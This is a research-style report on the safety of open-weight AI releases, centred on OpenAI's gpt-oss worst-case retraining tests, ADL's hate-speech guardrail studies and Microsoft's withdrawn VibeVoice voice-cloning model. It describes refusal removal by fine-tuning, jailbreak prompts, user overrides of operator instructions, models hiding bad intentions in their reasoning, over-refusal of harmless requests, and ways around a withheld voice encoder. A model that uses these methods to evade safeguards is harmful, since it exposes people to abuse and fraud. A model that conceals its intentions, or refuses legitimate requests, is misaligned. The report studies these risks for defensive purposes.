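Several of Meta's competitors have chosen permissive licences. DeepSeek published R1 under MIT in January 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 that April, and OpenAI used the same licence for gpt-oss in August. Developers can choose new terms for every release, so each family's latest model at the end of 2026 may have a different licence.

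The share of models on Hugging Face with restrictive licences also seems to have fallen. RAIL and Llama 2 licences together covered 26 percent of licensed models in January 2024. In April 2025 Jewitt and colleagues put all machine-learning licences at 19 percent, though the number of models with such licences had grown from about 45,000 to 115,000. The two studies sorted licences differently, and Jewitt and colleagues could not classify 13.5 percent of them, so the share may have fallen less than these figures imply, or not at all.

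A switch from Llama's terms to Apache 2.0 changes almost nothing for a harasser, but a firm's lawyers lose a written list of forbidden uses and have to rely on the law and any rules the firm sets itself.

California's AI Transparency Act makes one kind of licence term compulsory. The Act requires large developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Henderson and Lemley explain that a developer who licenses a model must also require the licensee by contract to keep the marking system working. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the system, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, though a licensee with open weights would still have the file.

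## gpt-oss, 2025: refusal training and worst-case tests before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy, but relied mainly on refusal training to limit misuse. Because OpenAI knew that people could train the refusals away, before the release it retrained the larger model as an attacker might and measured how dangerous the result was.

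The larger model has 117 billion parameters and needs one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with the right software they can search the web and run programs.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the protections built into the weights. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data. It then used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. It also trained the models to put the chatbot operator's instructions above the user's. Companies that build products on gpt-oss may need to add their own safeguards, because the downloaded models lack some protections that OpenAI's hosted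 services have.

### Retraining the model as an attacker would

Developers who published weights had usually estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI pointed out that this measures only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

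OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss-120b without refusals, and trained some of them to be as capable as possible in biology or in cyberattacks. It kept all of these versions private. Removing the refusals was easy for a team with OpenAI's resources. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability to answer hard science questions.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, by a small margin. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice real help with creating a known biological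 threat. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

If anything, the comparison was biased against gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other companies' models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI also showed its method to outside experts, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts marked as most urgent.

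One weakness is that the standard of comparison moved during testing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek's R1 as the main rival. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Marginal-risk reasoning judges each release against the models already available, so small increases in risk can accumulate. However, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold, so the decision did not depend entirely on what others had released.

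OpenAI limited the retraining to biology and cybersecurity because its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs such tests, addresses severe harm. The framework's only other category is AI that improves itself, which Wallace and colleagues left out because gpt-oss was far below the threshold. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that nearly all published frontier safety policies likewise set their triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

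### Hate and harassment, with the refusals in place

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hateful requests only in its released form. On OpenAI's older set of requests, both gpt-oss models and two closed models each gave safe replies 99.6 percent of the time in a category combining hate, threatening harassment and extremist propaganda. OpenAI said its recent models did so well on this set that it no longer gave a useful signal. A newer set uses longer conversations, closer to the ones people have with OpenAI's products.

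| Replies judged safe | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (closed) | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 89.5% | 90.1% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Threatening hate | 89.8% | 82.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Extremism | 93.2% | 95.1% | 93.2% | 91.9% |

The larger model matched or beat both closed models in every row. It still gave unsafe replies to about one in six harassment requests. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. A language model graded the replies against OpenAI's own policies, which were also used to train gpt-oss.

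The models also resisted most jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests for abuse, disinformation and hate, gpt-oss-120b gave safe replies 99.3 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b did so 98.2 percent of the time.

These figures are useful to a company that wants a polite customer-service bot, and they suggest that someone who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for insults will often not get them. They do not cover the retrained model, for which OpenAI published no hate-speech results. Since that model refused almost nothing, it would presumably write abuse on request.

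Many older models would also write hate speech on request, so a worst-case test for hate speech would have to measure something other than whether the model complies. Getting accounts has probably limited mass abuse more than writing text has. A useful test would therefore measure whether gpt-oss, which can use software tools, is better than earlier open models at keeping a campaign running in a simulated social network. OpenAI's tests of biology and hacking did not measure this.

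### No test of impersonation

The model card's categories of forbidden content do not include impersonation. The closest are personal data and non-violent crime, and neither measures whether the model can pass as a particular person or will attempt to when asked.

One of OpenAI's accuracy tests asked for publicly available facts about people. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 30 percent of the questions correctly and 49 percent wrongly, so an impostor who relied on the model's memory would make many mistakes. But a swindler who has a student's messages can supply the facts, and the student's parents' names would not have been in the training data anyway.

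The worst-case method would suit impersonation well. OpenAI could have repeated Shi and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss in place of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the new model fooled more friends of the people it impersonated.

*Who are you?* (2026) describes a system built to imitate one of its authors, using ten years of that person's digital conversations. Judges who had to pick the real author chose the system over the author's own friends in seven of ten rounds, and chose the author over the system in 13 of 20. With only twenty participants and so few rounds, either result could easily be chance. Gupta and Ishihara recommend repeating impersonation tests periodically because the models keep improving, and the weeks before an open-weight release would be a sensible time for one.

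### ADL's test of 17 open models

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, a study of how open models respond to hateful and dangerous requests. Researchers put ten prompts to 17 open models, ten times each, and collected 1,700 replies. They put the same prompts to two closed OpenAI models for comparison.

The researchers wrote the prompts as a clever person without technical skills might. Some asked for hateful text and others for dangerous information, such as how to make explosives. The Forward's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* quotes several, including one in which the user's grandmother had fallen downstairs and would die unless the model explained an antisemitic stereotype. The article objects that the prompts were too elaborate to support ADL's claim that people can "easily" manipulate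 the models. The Forward is right that few people would stumble on such a prompt, but pasting one in takes no skill, and someone who wants hateful text has a reason to try several.

ADL gave each model a "guardrail score" out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84, the highest of the open models apart from gpt-oss-20b, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 94, but its newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4. Both closed models came from OpenAI, so the study provides little evidence about closed models in general.

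Results varied as much by prompt as by model. A request for material denying the Holocaust produced harmful content in 14 percent of replies, or roughly two dozen of 170. Two or three models may have complied nearly every time, or many may have complied occasionally. A prompt about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content in 68 percent of replies. Another, which asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, did so in 44 percent, though the addresses were often wrong.

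### Why gpt-oss-20b scored 99

gpt-oss-20b got the highest score of all, 99 out of 100, largely because it refused almost every prompt. ADL recognised that this inflated the score and left the model out of most of its results. The formula explains the problem:

score = *w*₁ × refusal rate + *w*₂ × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) × (1 − harmful rate)

"Evasion" here means the model gives the harmful content after a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only". The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ varied, and refusal counted for more on the most dangerous prompts. Software measured all three rates by searching for telltale words and phrases. Suppose each part of the score has a weight of one third.

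| How a model answers every prompt | Refusal rate | Evasion rate | Harmful rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A careful rebuttal without any listed word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| The same rebuttal, with the word "murder" in it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| A polite essay denying the Holocaust, without any listed word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

ADL's software counted words such as "kill", "murder", "racist" and "discriminate" as harmful. It could therefore flag a rebuttal of Holocaust denial, which would be hard to write without some of these words, and miss a denial that avoided them, as one easily can. ADL says its researchers also reviewed replies by hand and concentrated on unambiguous terms, so the real errors were probably less extreme than in the table. It accepts that some replies may be in the wrong category.

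Counting refusals also penalises good answers. In one prompt, a supposed high-school student asked for a neutral account of why accusations of Jewish influence over finance persist, with reasons for and against. ADL called the open models' failure to refuse it "profound", but a teacher would want the student to learn where the accusation came from and why it is false. ADL accepts in its conclusion that a model can safely answer some such questions if it steers the user away from hate. It also attributes GPT-5's low score partly to OpenAI having trained the model to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o refused.

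ADL described the work as an exploratory case study with a narrow set of prompts, and did not report the settings it ran the models with. Its finding that refusals vary widely between open models is believable, but the exact ranking is less reliable. Ten prompts are too few to support its suggestion that open models may be unfit for anything except safety research.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give stronger evidence that refusals are a poor measure of safety. They tested 21 older open models on 7.1 million prompts and replies, using two language models instead of keywords to judge the replies. The models' rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones were practically uncorrelated. In one test, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41 percent of harmless requests but still gave harmful replies to 12 percent of toxic ones. Alibaba's Qwen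 2.5 7B refused under 1 percent of the harmless requests and complied with an even smaller share of the toxic ones.

Some mistaken refusals affect the people the training should protect. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to reply because the answer might seem discriminatory. Others affect moderators. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models refused between 2.7 and 32.5 percent of requests to rewrite hateful messages without the hate, depending on the model and the dataset, which left the abuse in those messages unchanged.

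### Tests published in 2026

ADL's next study, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), used a broader method. ADL held more than 25,000 conversations with six models, including DeepSeek and Llama, and both people and AI systems judged the replies. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, scored highest, with 80 out of 100. The models did worst at summarising documents, a task in which some presented arguments for hateful theories without any objection. ADL designed the test around average users rather than people with bad intentions, so it measures accidental harm better than deliberate misuse.

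Another benchmark, *SSP-Bench* (2026), reverses ADL's order for OpenAI's closed models. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 3.2 percent of hate-related prompts and GPT-4o to 13.6 percent. Both sizes of gpt-oss did better still, at 0.45 percent. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was at 6.3 percent, less than half GPT-4o's rate, although ADL had placed Gemma-3 last. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, and a buyer who had read only one could easily have chosen the wrong model.

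In *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google claims major gains over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. Google tested the models without filters, which is the right way to test weights that strangers will run. But in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 ranked ninth of 11 open models on hate speech and incitement. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B ranked first and gpt-oss-120b second, ahead of several models released a year after it. The two Llama 3 models, the oldest in the group, ranked last.

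Refusal training for hate speech has thus improved in the best open models, and some now refuse more reliably than closed models that millions of people have used. But all these tests were run on models with their refusal training intact. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the safety organisation FAR.AI could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested.

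### Removing hateful text before training

If people can undo refusals, a developer might instead filter harmful material out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open weights. In the studies they cite, models that had never seen the hazardous material resisted later retraining much better than models corrected afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. They add that a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and that nobody can yet reliably tell which texts produce which abilities.

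OpenAI's own experience was less encouraging. It had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well in biology once Wallace and colleagues had removed the refusals from both. However, halving the data is a much milder step than removing it entirely.

Hate speech is harder to keep out of a model than the details of a pathogen, because it requires little knowledge. The Middlebury researchers needed only a few manifestos to train their copy of GPT-2 to produce it, and an abuser could also paste examples into the prompt.

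*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising toxicity. Such a model would be a poor starting point for a charity that wanted to build a hate-speech detector.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and argued that some toxic text in the training data can make the finished model safer. They trained small models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they added 4chan posts from the dataset Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model politer and used the Perspective API to score its output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

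| Treatment after the first training | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Does the treatment come with a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | – |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | No |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | No |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | No |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | Yes |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | Yes |

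Steering means adjusting the model's internal signals while it writes, to push them away from the pattern associated with toxic language. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so steering can target it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering had little effect. Most treatments worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10 percent of the training data, and Li and colleagues warn that the best share may differ for a larger model.

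The result gives a company that runs its own chatbot good reason to reconsider removing every offensive post from its data. It is less helpful to a developer who publishes weights, because steering is applied while the model runs. An abuser could leave it out, like a filter, and would then have a model with a toxicity score of 49.5, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on clean data. The method in the last row, training on preferred replies, is more promising because it changes the weights, but Li and colleagues did not test whether that protection survives retraining.

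A strong automated jailbreak was tested on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it worked 80 percent of the time on the model trained on clean data and 82 percent on the model trained with 4chan data. With strong steering, it worked 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model, but with only 200 requests that difference could be chance.

### Filters for people who want them

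Several companies now publish safety filters as separate models. Since 2023, Meta has released the Llama Guard models, which check content against a list of hazards that includes hate. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that takes a written policy and a piece of text and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy.

A policy in plain words gives the operator more control. Moderators of a forum for gay men could allow members to use certain words about themselves that the fixed word list used by Dinan and colleagues would have flagged. The operator of a companionship app could write a rule against the bot claiming to be human, which would have caught BlenderBot's claim to have three girls at home. The moderators would still have to check how well the filter follows their rules.

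Newer filters are also small enough to run cheaply, but their accuracy varies widely from test to test. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a filter that Nvidia based on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It caught 94 percent of the harmful material in one multilingual test and 56 percent in a second. The four competing filters caught between 38 and 51 percent in the second test. A company that serves customers in several languages would need to test a filter on its own conversations before relying on it.

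Operators of gpt-oss have particular reasons to add a separate check on each reply. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI deliberately did not train the models to keep it clean, because it feared they would learn to hide bad intentions instead. It advises developers not to show users the reasoning unfiltered. The models are also worse than o4-mini at following an operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instructions 78 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64 percent, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini. An instruction such as "never say you are a person" therefore protects less well than a separate check.

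None of this restrains an abuser, who can leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues think that published filters still prevent accidents, give other developers something to build on and deter unskilled misusers. The first two claims are plainly true, but the third is doubtful for a downloaded model, because the unskilled misuser would have to install the filter.

### The 2026 framework for frontier open weights

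The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed guidance yet on releasing powerful open-weight models. It extends OpenAI's 2025 approach into a general rule that developers should treat worst-case tests, in which the model is deliberately retrained, as a necessary step before publishing weights. But it doesn't name hate speech or the impersonation of individuals. Its closest warning is that unlabelled AI content makes deepfakes, phishing and large-scale persuasion harder to detect.

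Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. A developer may freely publish the weights of a "green" model, one whose risk would stay acceptable even if someone removed its refusals. A "yellow" model calls for a restricted or staged release, and a "red" one should stay private. To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could cope.

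For hate speech, the last of these questions would matter most, but a judgement about society as a whole would obscure the risk in small forums, where the added risk is greatest. Answering the third question for impersonation would require the experiment that OpenAI did not run.

Developers are unlikely to use the framework this way because Tse and colleagues wrote it for models near the frontier of AI capability. For models well below the frontier, they recommend only simplified tests and industry self-governance. The Llama model in Shi and colleagues' experiment was small.

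## VibeVoice, 2025: a conversational voice model withdrawn after misuse

Twenty days after OpenAI published gpt-oss, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that could imitate people's voices. It takes a written script and a short recording of each speaker, and produces up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four people. Microsoft meant it for research on podcasts and similar audio. VibeVoice had no refusal training, OpenAI's main safeguard, because Microsoft published it without training it beyond the first stage and the model only reads out the script it receives. Microsoft relied on usage terms, a spoken disclaimer and a watermark, then withdrew much of the release after eleven days.

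### From release to withdrawal

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 in two sizes, built around language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*, every audio file was to carry an audible sign and a digital watermark showing that it was machine-made. On the download page for the smaller size, *VibeVoice 1.5B*, Microsoft also said it logged users' requests in scrambled form and promised quarterly statistics on abuse. Such a log cannot cover people who run the model on their own computers.

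On 5 September, Microsoft disabled the GitHub repository where it had published the project's code. Its first explanation survives in a user's copy of the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft said it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" and would keep the repository closed "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

Microsoft could not have met that condition, since people already had the weights and the code. It later rewrote the notice under the same date. In the current version (*VibeVoice*, 2025), Microsoft reports only that it has removed the speech-generation code. The user's copy has the old wording next to news from 9 December, so Microsoft had reopened the repository for a new model while still describing it as disabled. The second notice is more accurate, but it omits the only standard Microsoft had set for bringing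 the code back.

Microsoft did not explain in either notice what the misuse was. In its *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation, it replaced the installation instructions with a line giving "widespread misuse" as the reason. It did not say how many cases it had found, whether they involved real people's voices, whether anyone lost money or how it learned of them. The term "out-of-scope use" is too broad to identify the problem, because Microsoft's list of such uses ranged from ransom calls to background music and unsupported languages. "Widespread misuse" suggests something more serious than background music, but another developer cannot tell whether to expect fraud, political fakes or celebrity jokes.

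### How a recording steers the model

Researchers have had the most success making a text model write like a particular person by fine-tuning it on thousands of that person's messages. VibeVoice can copy a voice without fine-tuning. *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

1. A voice encoder, which Microsoft calls an acoustic tokenizer, turns the recording into lists of numbers that capture the speaker's tone and rhythm. It produces 7.5 lists per second, so a ten-second recording becomes 75 lists.
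2. The program puts these lists in front of the script and labels each line with its speaker.
3. The language model works out what should come next, given the recordings, the script and all the speech so far. A smaller network turns its answer into the next list of numbers.
4. A decoder turns that list into about an eighth of a second of sound. The program adds the result to the conversation and repeats the last two steps.

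Generating ninety minutes of speech takes 40,500 steps. The smaller model can handle that many because Peng and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens.

The network in the third step starts from random noise and removes it in ten rounds. In each round it estimates the noise twice, once with the recordings and script and once without them, and combines the two estimates:

final estimate = without + 1.3 × (with − without)

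The program exaggerates the difference that the recordings and script make. If a number is 0.20 without them and 0.50 with them, the program uses 0.59.

The model does not need a transcript of the recording. A scammer imitating a student could use a clip from a video she posted, whatever she says in it, and write a new script in which she asks her parents for money.

### What VibeVoice added to existing models

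Voice cloning was already available when VibeVoice came out. The Decoder mentions Resemble AI's open-source model Chatterbox, which could generate expressive voices almost in real time on a graphics card with 5 or 6 gigabytes of memory. The risk VibeVoice added therefore depends on how much better it was than such models.

Peng and colleagues had 24 people listen to eight podcast scripts performed by six models. The listeners rated realism from 1 to 5. Software also scored how closely each generated voice matched the recording it was supposed to copy.

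| Model | Are the weights public? | Realism, 1–5 | Similarity to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice 7B | Withdrawn by Microsoft | 3.71 | 0.692 |
| VibeVoice 1.5B | Yes | 3.59 | 0.548 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (Google) | No | 3.55 | Not measured |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | No | 3.34 | 0.623 |
| Higgs Audio V2 (Boson AI) | Yes | 2.95 | 0.543 |
| CSM (Sesame) | Yes | 2.89 | 0.685 |

The larger VibeVoice copied voices only slightly better than CSM, which had been public since March 2025. In a separate test of podcasts under 12 minutes, CosyVoice2, another open model, scored 0.73 for voice similarity against VibeVoice's 0.75. VibeVoice's advantage was that it sounded more like a natural conversation. Individual ratings varied by about a point, so its small lead over Gemini may be chance, but its 0.82-point lead over CSM is much harder to explain by chance.

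VibeVoice probably added little to the fraud against the student's parents. One short call doesn't need four speakers or 90 minutes of audio, and existing open models could copy her voice. VibeVoice was more useful to someone who wanted to fake a long recorded conversation, such as a leaked meeting between two politicians.

The similarity scores also give some support for withdrawing the larger model and keeping the smaller one, which was clearly worse at copying voices. Microsoft did not give this as its reason.

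### The weights and copies that remain

In the summer of 2026, Microsoft still offered the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, on its Hugging Face page, with the weight files it had uploaded a year earlier. Its list of VibeVoice models no longer included the larger model, and it showed about 35,000 downloads of the smaller one in a month.

| Part | From Microsoft | From others |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B weights, with voice encoder | Still available | Copies available |
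| 7B weights, with voice encoder | Withdrawn | Copies available |
| Speech-generation code | Removed | Available in a community version and from Hugging Face |
| Online playground for the 1.5B model | Disabled | – |

Microsoft removed the code but left the weights in place, roughly as it had chosen to do with DialoGPT in 2019, and with much the same result. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirrors the model family and restores the missing code from a community version. A Hugging Face account named VibeVoice offers the larger model with instructions for cloning a voice in about thirty lines of Python, using Hugging Face's own software library. That page repeats Microsoft's statement about logging requests, although the instructions are for running the model on one's own computer.

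Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and redistribute the files. The person who posted another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, cites that permission and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. The same person found the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, where Microsoft had also posted them. A developer that wants to withdraw a model therefore has to remember every site where it posted the weights.

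Microsoft's terms are contradictory. Microsoft stated in the model's documentation that the release was not "intended or licensed" for imitating someone's voice without explicit, recorded consent, even for satire. It also excluded any use "prohibited by MIT License", but the MIT licence prohibits no particular use.

The withdrawal did remove the official instructions and the online playground, which were the easiest ways for people with few technical skills to use the model, and it signalled that Microsoft took the misuse seriously. It also made the research harder to reproduce. The paper Peng and colleagues published in 2026 still directs readers to the GitHub repository for the code and a trained model, but a scientist who wants to repeat their experiments has to rely on copies made by other people.

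### The December redesign

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, which uses a language model with half a billion parameters and supports one speaker at a time. It begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, fast enough for a live conversation. A model this fast that could also clone voices would be well suited to impersonating people over the phone. On the model's download page, Microsoft said it had removed the voice encoder so that users could not add their own voices.

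Users choose from voices that Microsoft has already encoded. According to the first announcement, this was to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to start speech faster. Anyone who needed another voice was to contact the team. By 16 December, the choices included voices in nine languages besides English and 11 styles of English voice.

The model itself could still copy voices. In Microsoft's tests it scored 0.695 for similarity on a standard set of recordings, compared with 0.643 for VALL-E 2, which the company had kept private in 2024. Microsoft could run the test because it had the encoder. Without the encoder, users can still use the voices supplied with the model, but to add another they need the skill to make an encoder or have to get one elsewhere.

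Leaving out the encoder is a much stronger barrier than leaving out DialoGPT's generation code. A replacement encoder is a neural network with about 340 million parameters that has to produce numbers in exactly the form this model expects. Fine-tuning the model on a person's recordings doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer would first have to encode them.

Someone who has the decoder could in principle get around this barrier by training a new encoder to reverse the decoder, or by adjusting the numbers for a voice until the output matches a recording. In February 2026 Hugging Face also added an encoder and decoder from the VibeVoice family to its library, and its *VibeVoice Acoustic Tokenizer* (2026) points to a separate download under Microsoft's name. The published descriptions of this encoder and of the one missing from the December model are very similar. If they share the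 same weights, Microsoft has already released the missing encoder. Most impostors would not bother with any of this, though, because the 1.5B model still clones voices without modification.

Fixed voices also don't prevent the broader kind of impersonation, in which a machine passes as human. A fraudster posing as a bank clerk needs only a pleasant, believable voice, because the customer doesn't know what the real clerk sounds like. But a limited set of voices is easier to detect, since a telephone company or social network could collect samples of all of them and look for matches. It cannot do this if each user brings a new voice.

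This safeguard is hardest on people who are losing their speech. Someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, might record her voice while she still can and want a model to speak with it later. With VibeVoice-Realtime, she would have to use a stranger's voice or ask Microsoft for help. Asking is workable for a few users, but as Meta found with OPT-175B, applications can quickly outnumber the staff available to read them. Consent is also easiest to establish in her case, since she is asking to copy her own voice.

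### VALL-E 2, CSM and Kyutai

Other developers have drawn the line at different points, and some have moved it.

| Model | Decision | Can an outsider clone a new voice with the released files? |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | Microsoft kept it private | No files released |
| CSM, March 2025 | Sesame published weights with usage rules | Yes |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B, July 2025 | Kyutai held back the voice encoder | Not without building an encoder |
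| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Microsoft published everything needed, then withdrew part | Yes |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, December 2025 | Microsoft held back the voice encoder | Not without finding or building an encoder |
| Kyutai Pocket TTS, January 2026 | Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access gate | Yes |

Microsoft's VALL-E 2 could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) records that the model's developers considered it too dangerous to publish, and that it had caused no documented harm. Microsoft is not known to have released it since. Yet about fourteen months after announcing VALL-E 2, the company published VibeVoice, which could also clone voices. It did not explain publicly why a danger that ruled out release in 2024 was acceptable in 2025. Better open models had appeared by then, which may have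 made the added risk seem smaller.

Sesame, a company that makes voice assistants, published a one-billion-parameter version of CSM under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its project page forbids users to imitate real people without their explicit consent. The code adds a watermark, but the key is public, and Sesame advises developers to replace it with a secret one. These measures don't stop someone who ignores the rules from imitating a real person, and CSM's high similarity score in Microsoft's comparison shows that the model is capable of it.

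In July 2025, two months before VibeVoice came out, the Paris research laboratory Kyutai released a speech model using the approach Microsoft later adopted. The model can copy the voice, intonation and mannerisms in a ten-second recording, so Kyutai kept the encoder private "to prevent abuse" and supplied hundreds of voices from existing research datasets (Kyutai, 2025). People could also donate their own voices to the collection, which gives a person with ALS a way to use her voice, but only if she lets everyone else use it too.

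Kyutai took a different approach half a year later, in January 2026, when it released Pocket TTS, a model with only 100 million parameters that runs on an ordinary processor. Kyutai advertises that users who run it locally can clone the voice in any recording. Its larger 2025 model still comes with supplied voices.

Kyutai offers everyone a version of Pocket TTS without voice cloning. It put the cloning weights behind an access gate, with terms that require the consent of the person whose voice is cloned, but used a Creative Commons licence that permits copying. OpenEnsemble's *pocket tts* is a copy of the cloning weights, published so that users of OpenEnsemble's software can install them "without the upstream access gate". OpenEnsemble repeats the ban on cloning without consent but removed the step at which people had to accept the terms.

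A licence that permits redistribution undermines an access gate because anyone who is given access can share the files with others, as the VibeVoice copies also show. Withholding the encoder avoids this problem because there is no file to copy.

Kyutai has other reasons to make cloning available. In February 2026 it put a demonstration of Invincible Voice online, an assistant that helps people with ALS take part in conversations. A small model that can clone a voice on a cheap computer would be valuable to someone with ALS, who could keep the recordings at home, but the same features also help swindlers.

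### Can listeners hear the difference?

Two experiments suggest that people cannot reliably detect voice clones by listening. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played participants real voices and clones made with a commercial service. When participants heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two voices to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a single voice was artificial, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60 percent of the time.

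*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with real voices and with AI voices that did not copy any particular person.

| What participants heard | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Real voices | 62% |
| Voice clones | 58% |
| Generic AI voices | 41% |

If half the recordings were real and half were clones, these listeners would be right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They did better with the generic voices, so Microsoft's redesigned model, which offers only supplied voices, might be easier to recognise as artificial. However, the supplied voices in VibeVoice-Realtime may come from recordings of real speakers, in which case the figure for clones is the better guide.

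Neither experiment tested a mother listening to her daughter. The participants did not know the speakers personally, and familiarity should make a fake easier to detect. But they were listening for fakes in a calm setting, while the mother may hear only a few frightened sentences over a poor telephone line, which makes detection harder. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

They also tested commercial tools. In the listening test by Peng and colleagues, listeners rated VibeVoice 7B more realistic than a model from ElevenLabs, a leading commercial provider, so there is little reason to expect open models to be much easier to detect. But that test asked people how natural a podcast sounded, and a voice can sound natural without accurately copying the person it imitates.

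Since listeners do so badly, a family is safer with a check that doesn't depend on the voice. The mother can hang up and call her daughter's usual number.

### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a faint signal that software can detect and people cannot hear. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe a system called AudioSeal, which consists of two neural networks. The first adds the signal to a recording:

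marked recording = original recording + faint signal

The second network looks for the signal. San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together, so the first learned to produce signals that the second could find. They also used masking, a feature of human hearing in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and pitch, so the first network learned to put more of the signal where speech would cover it.

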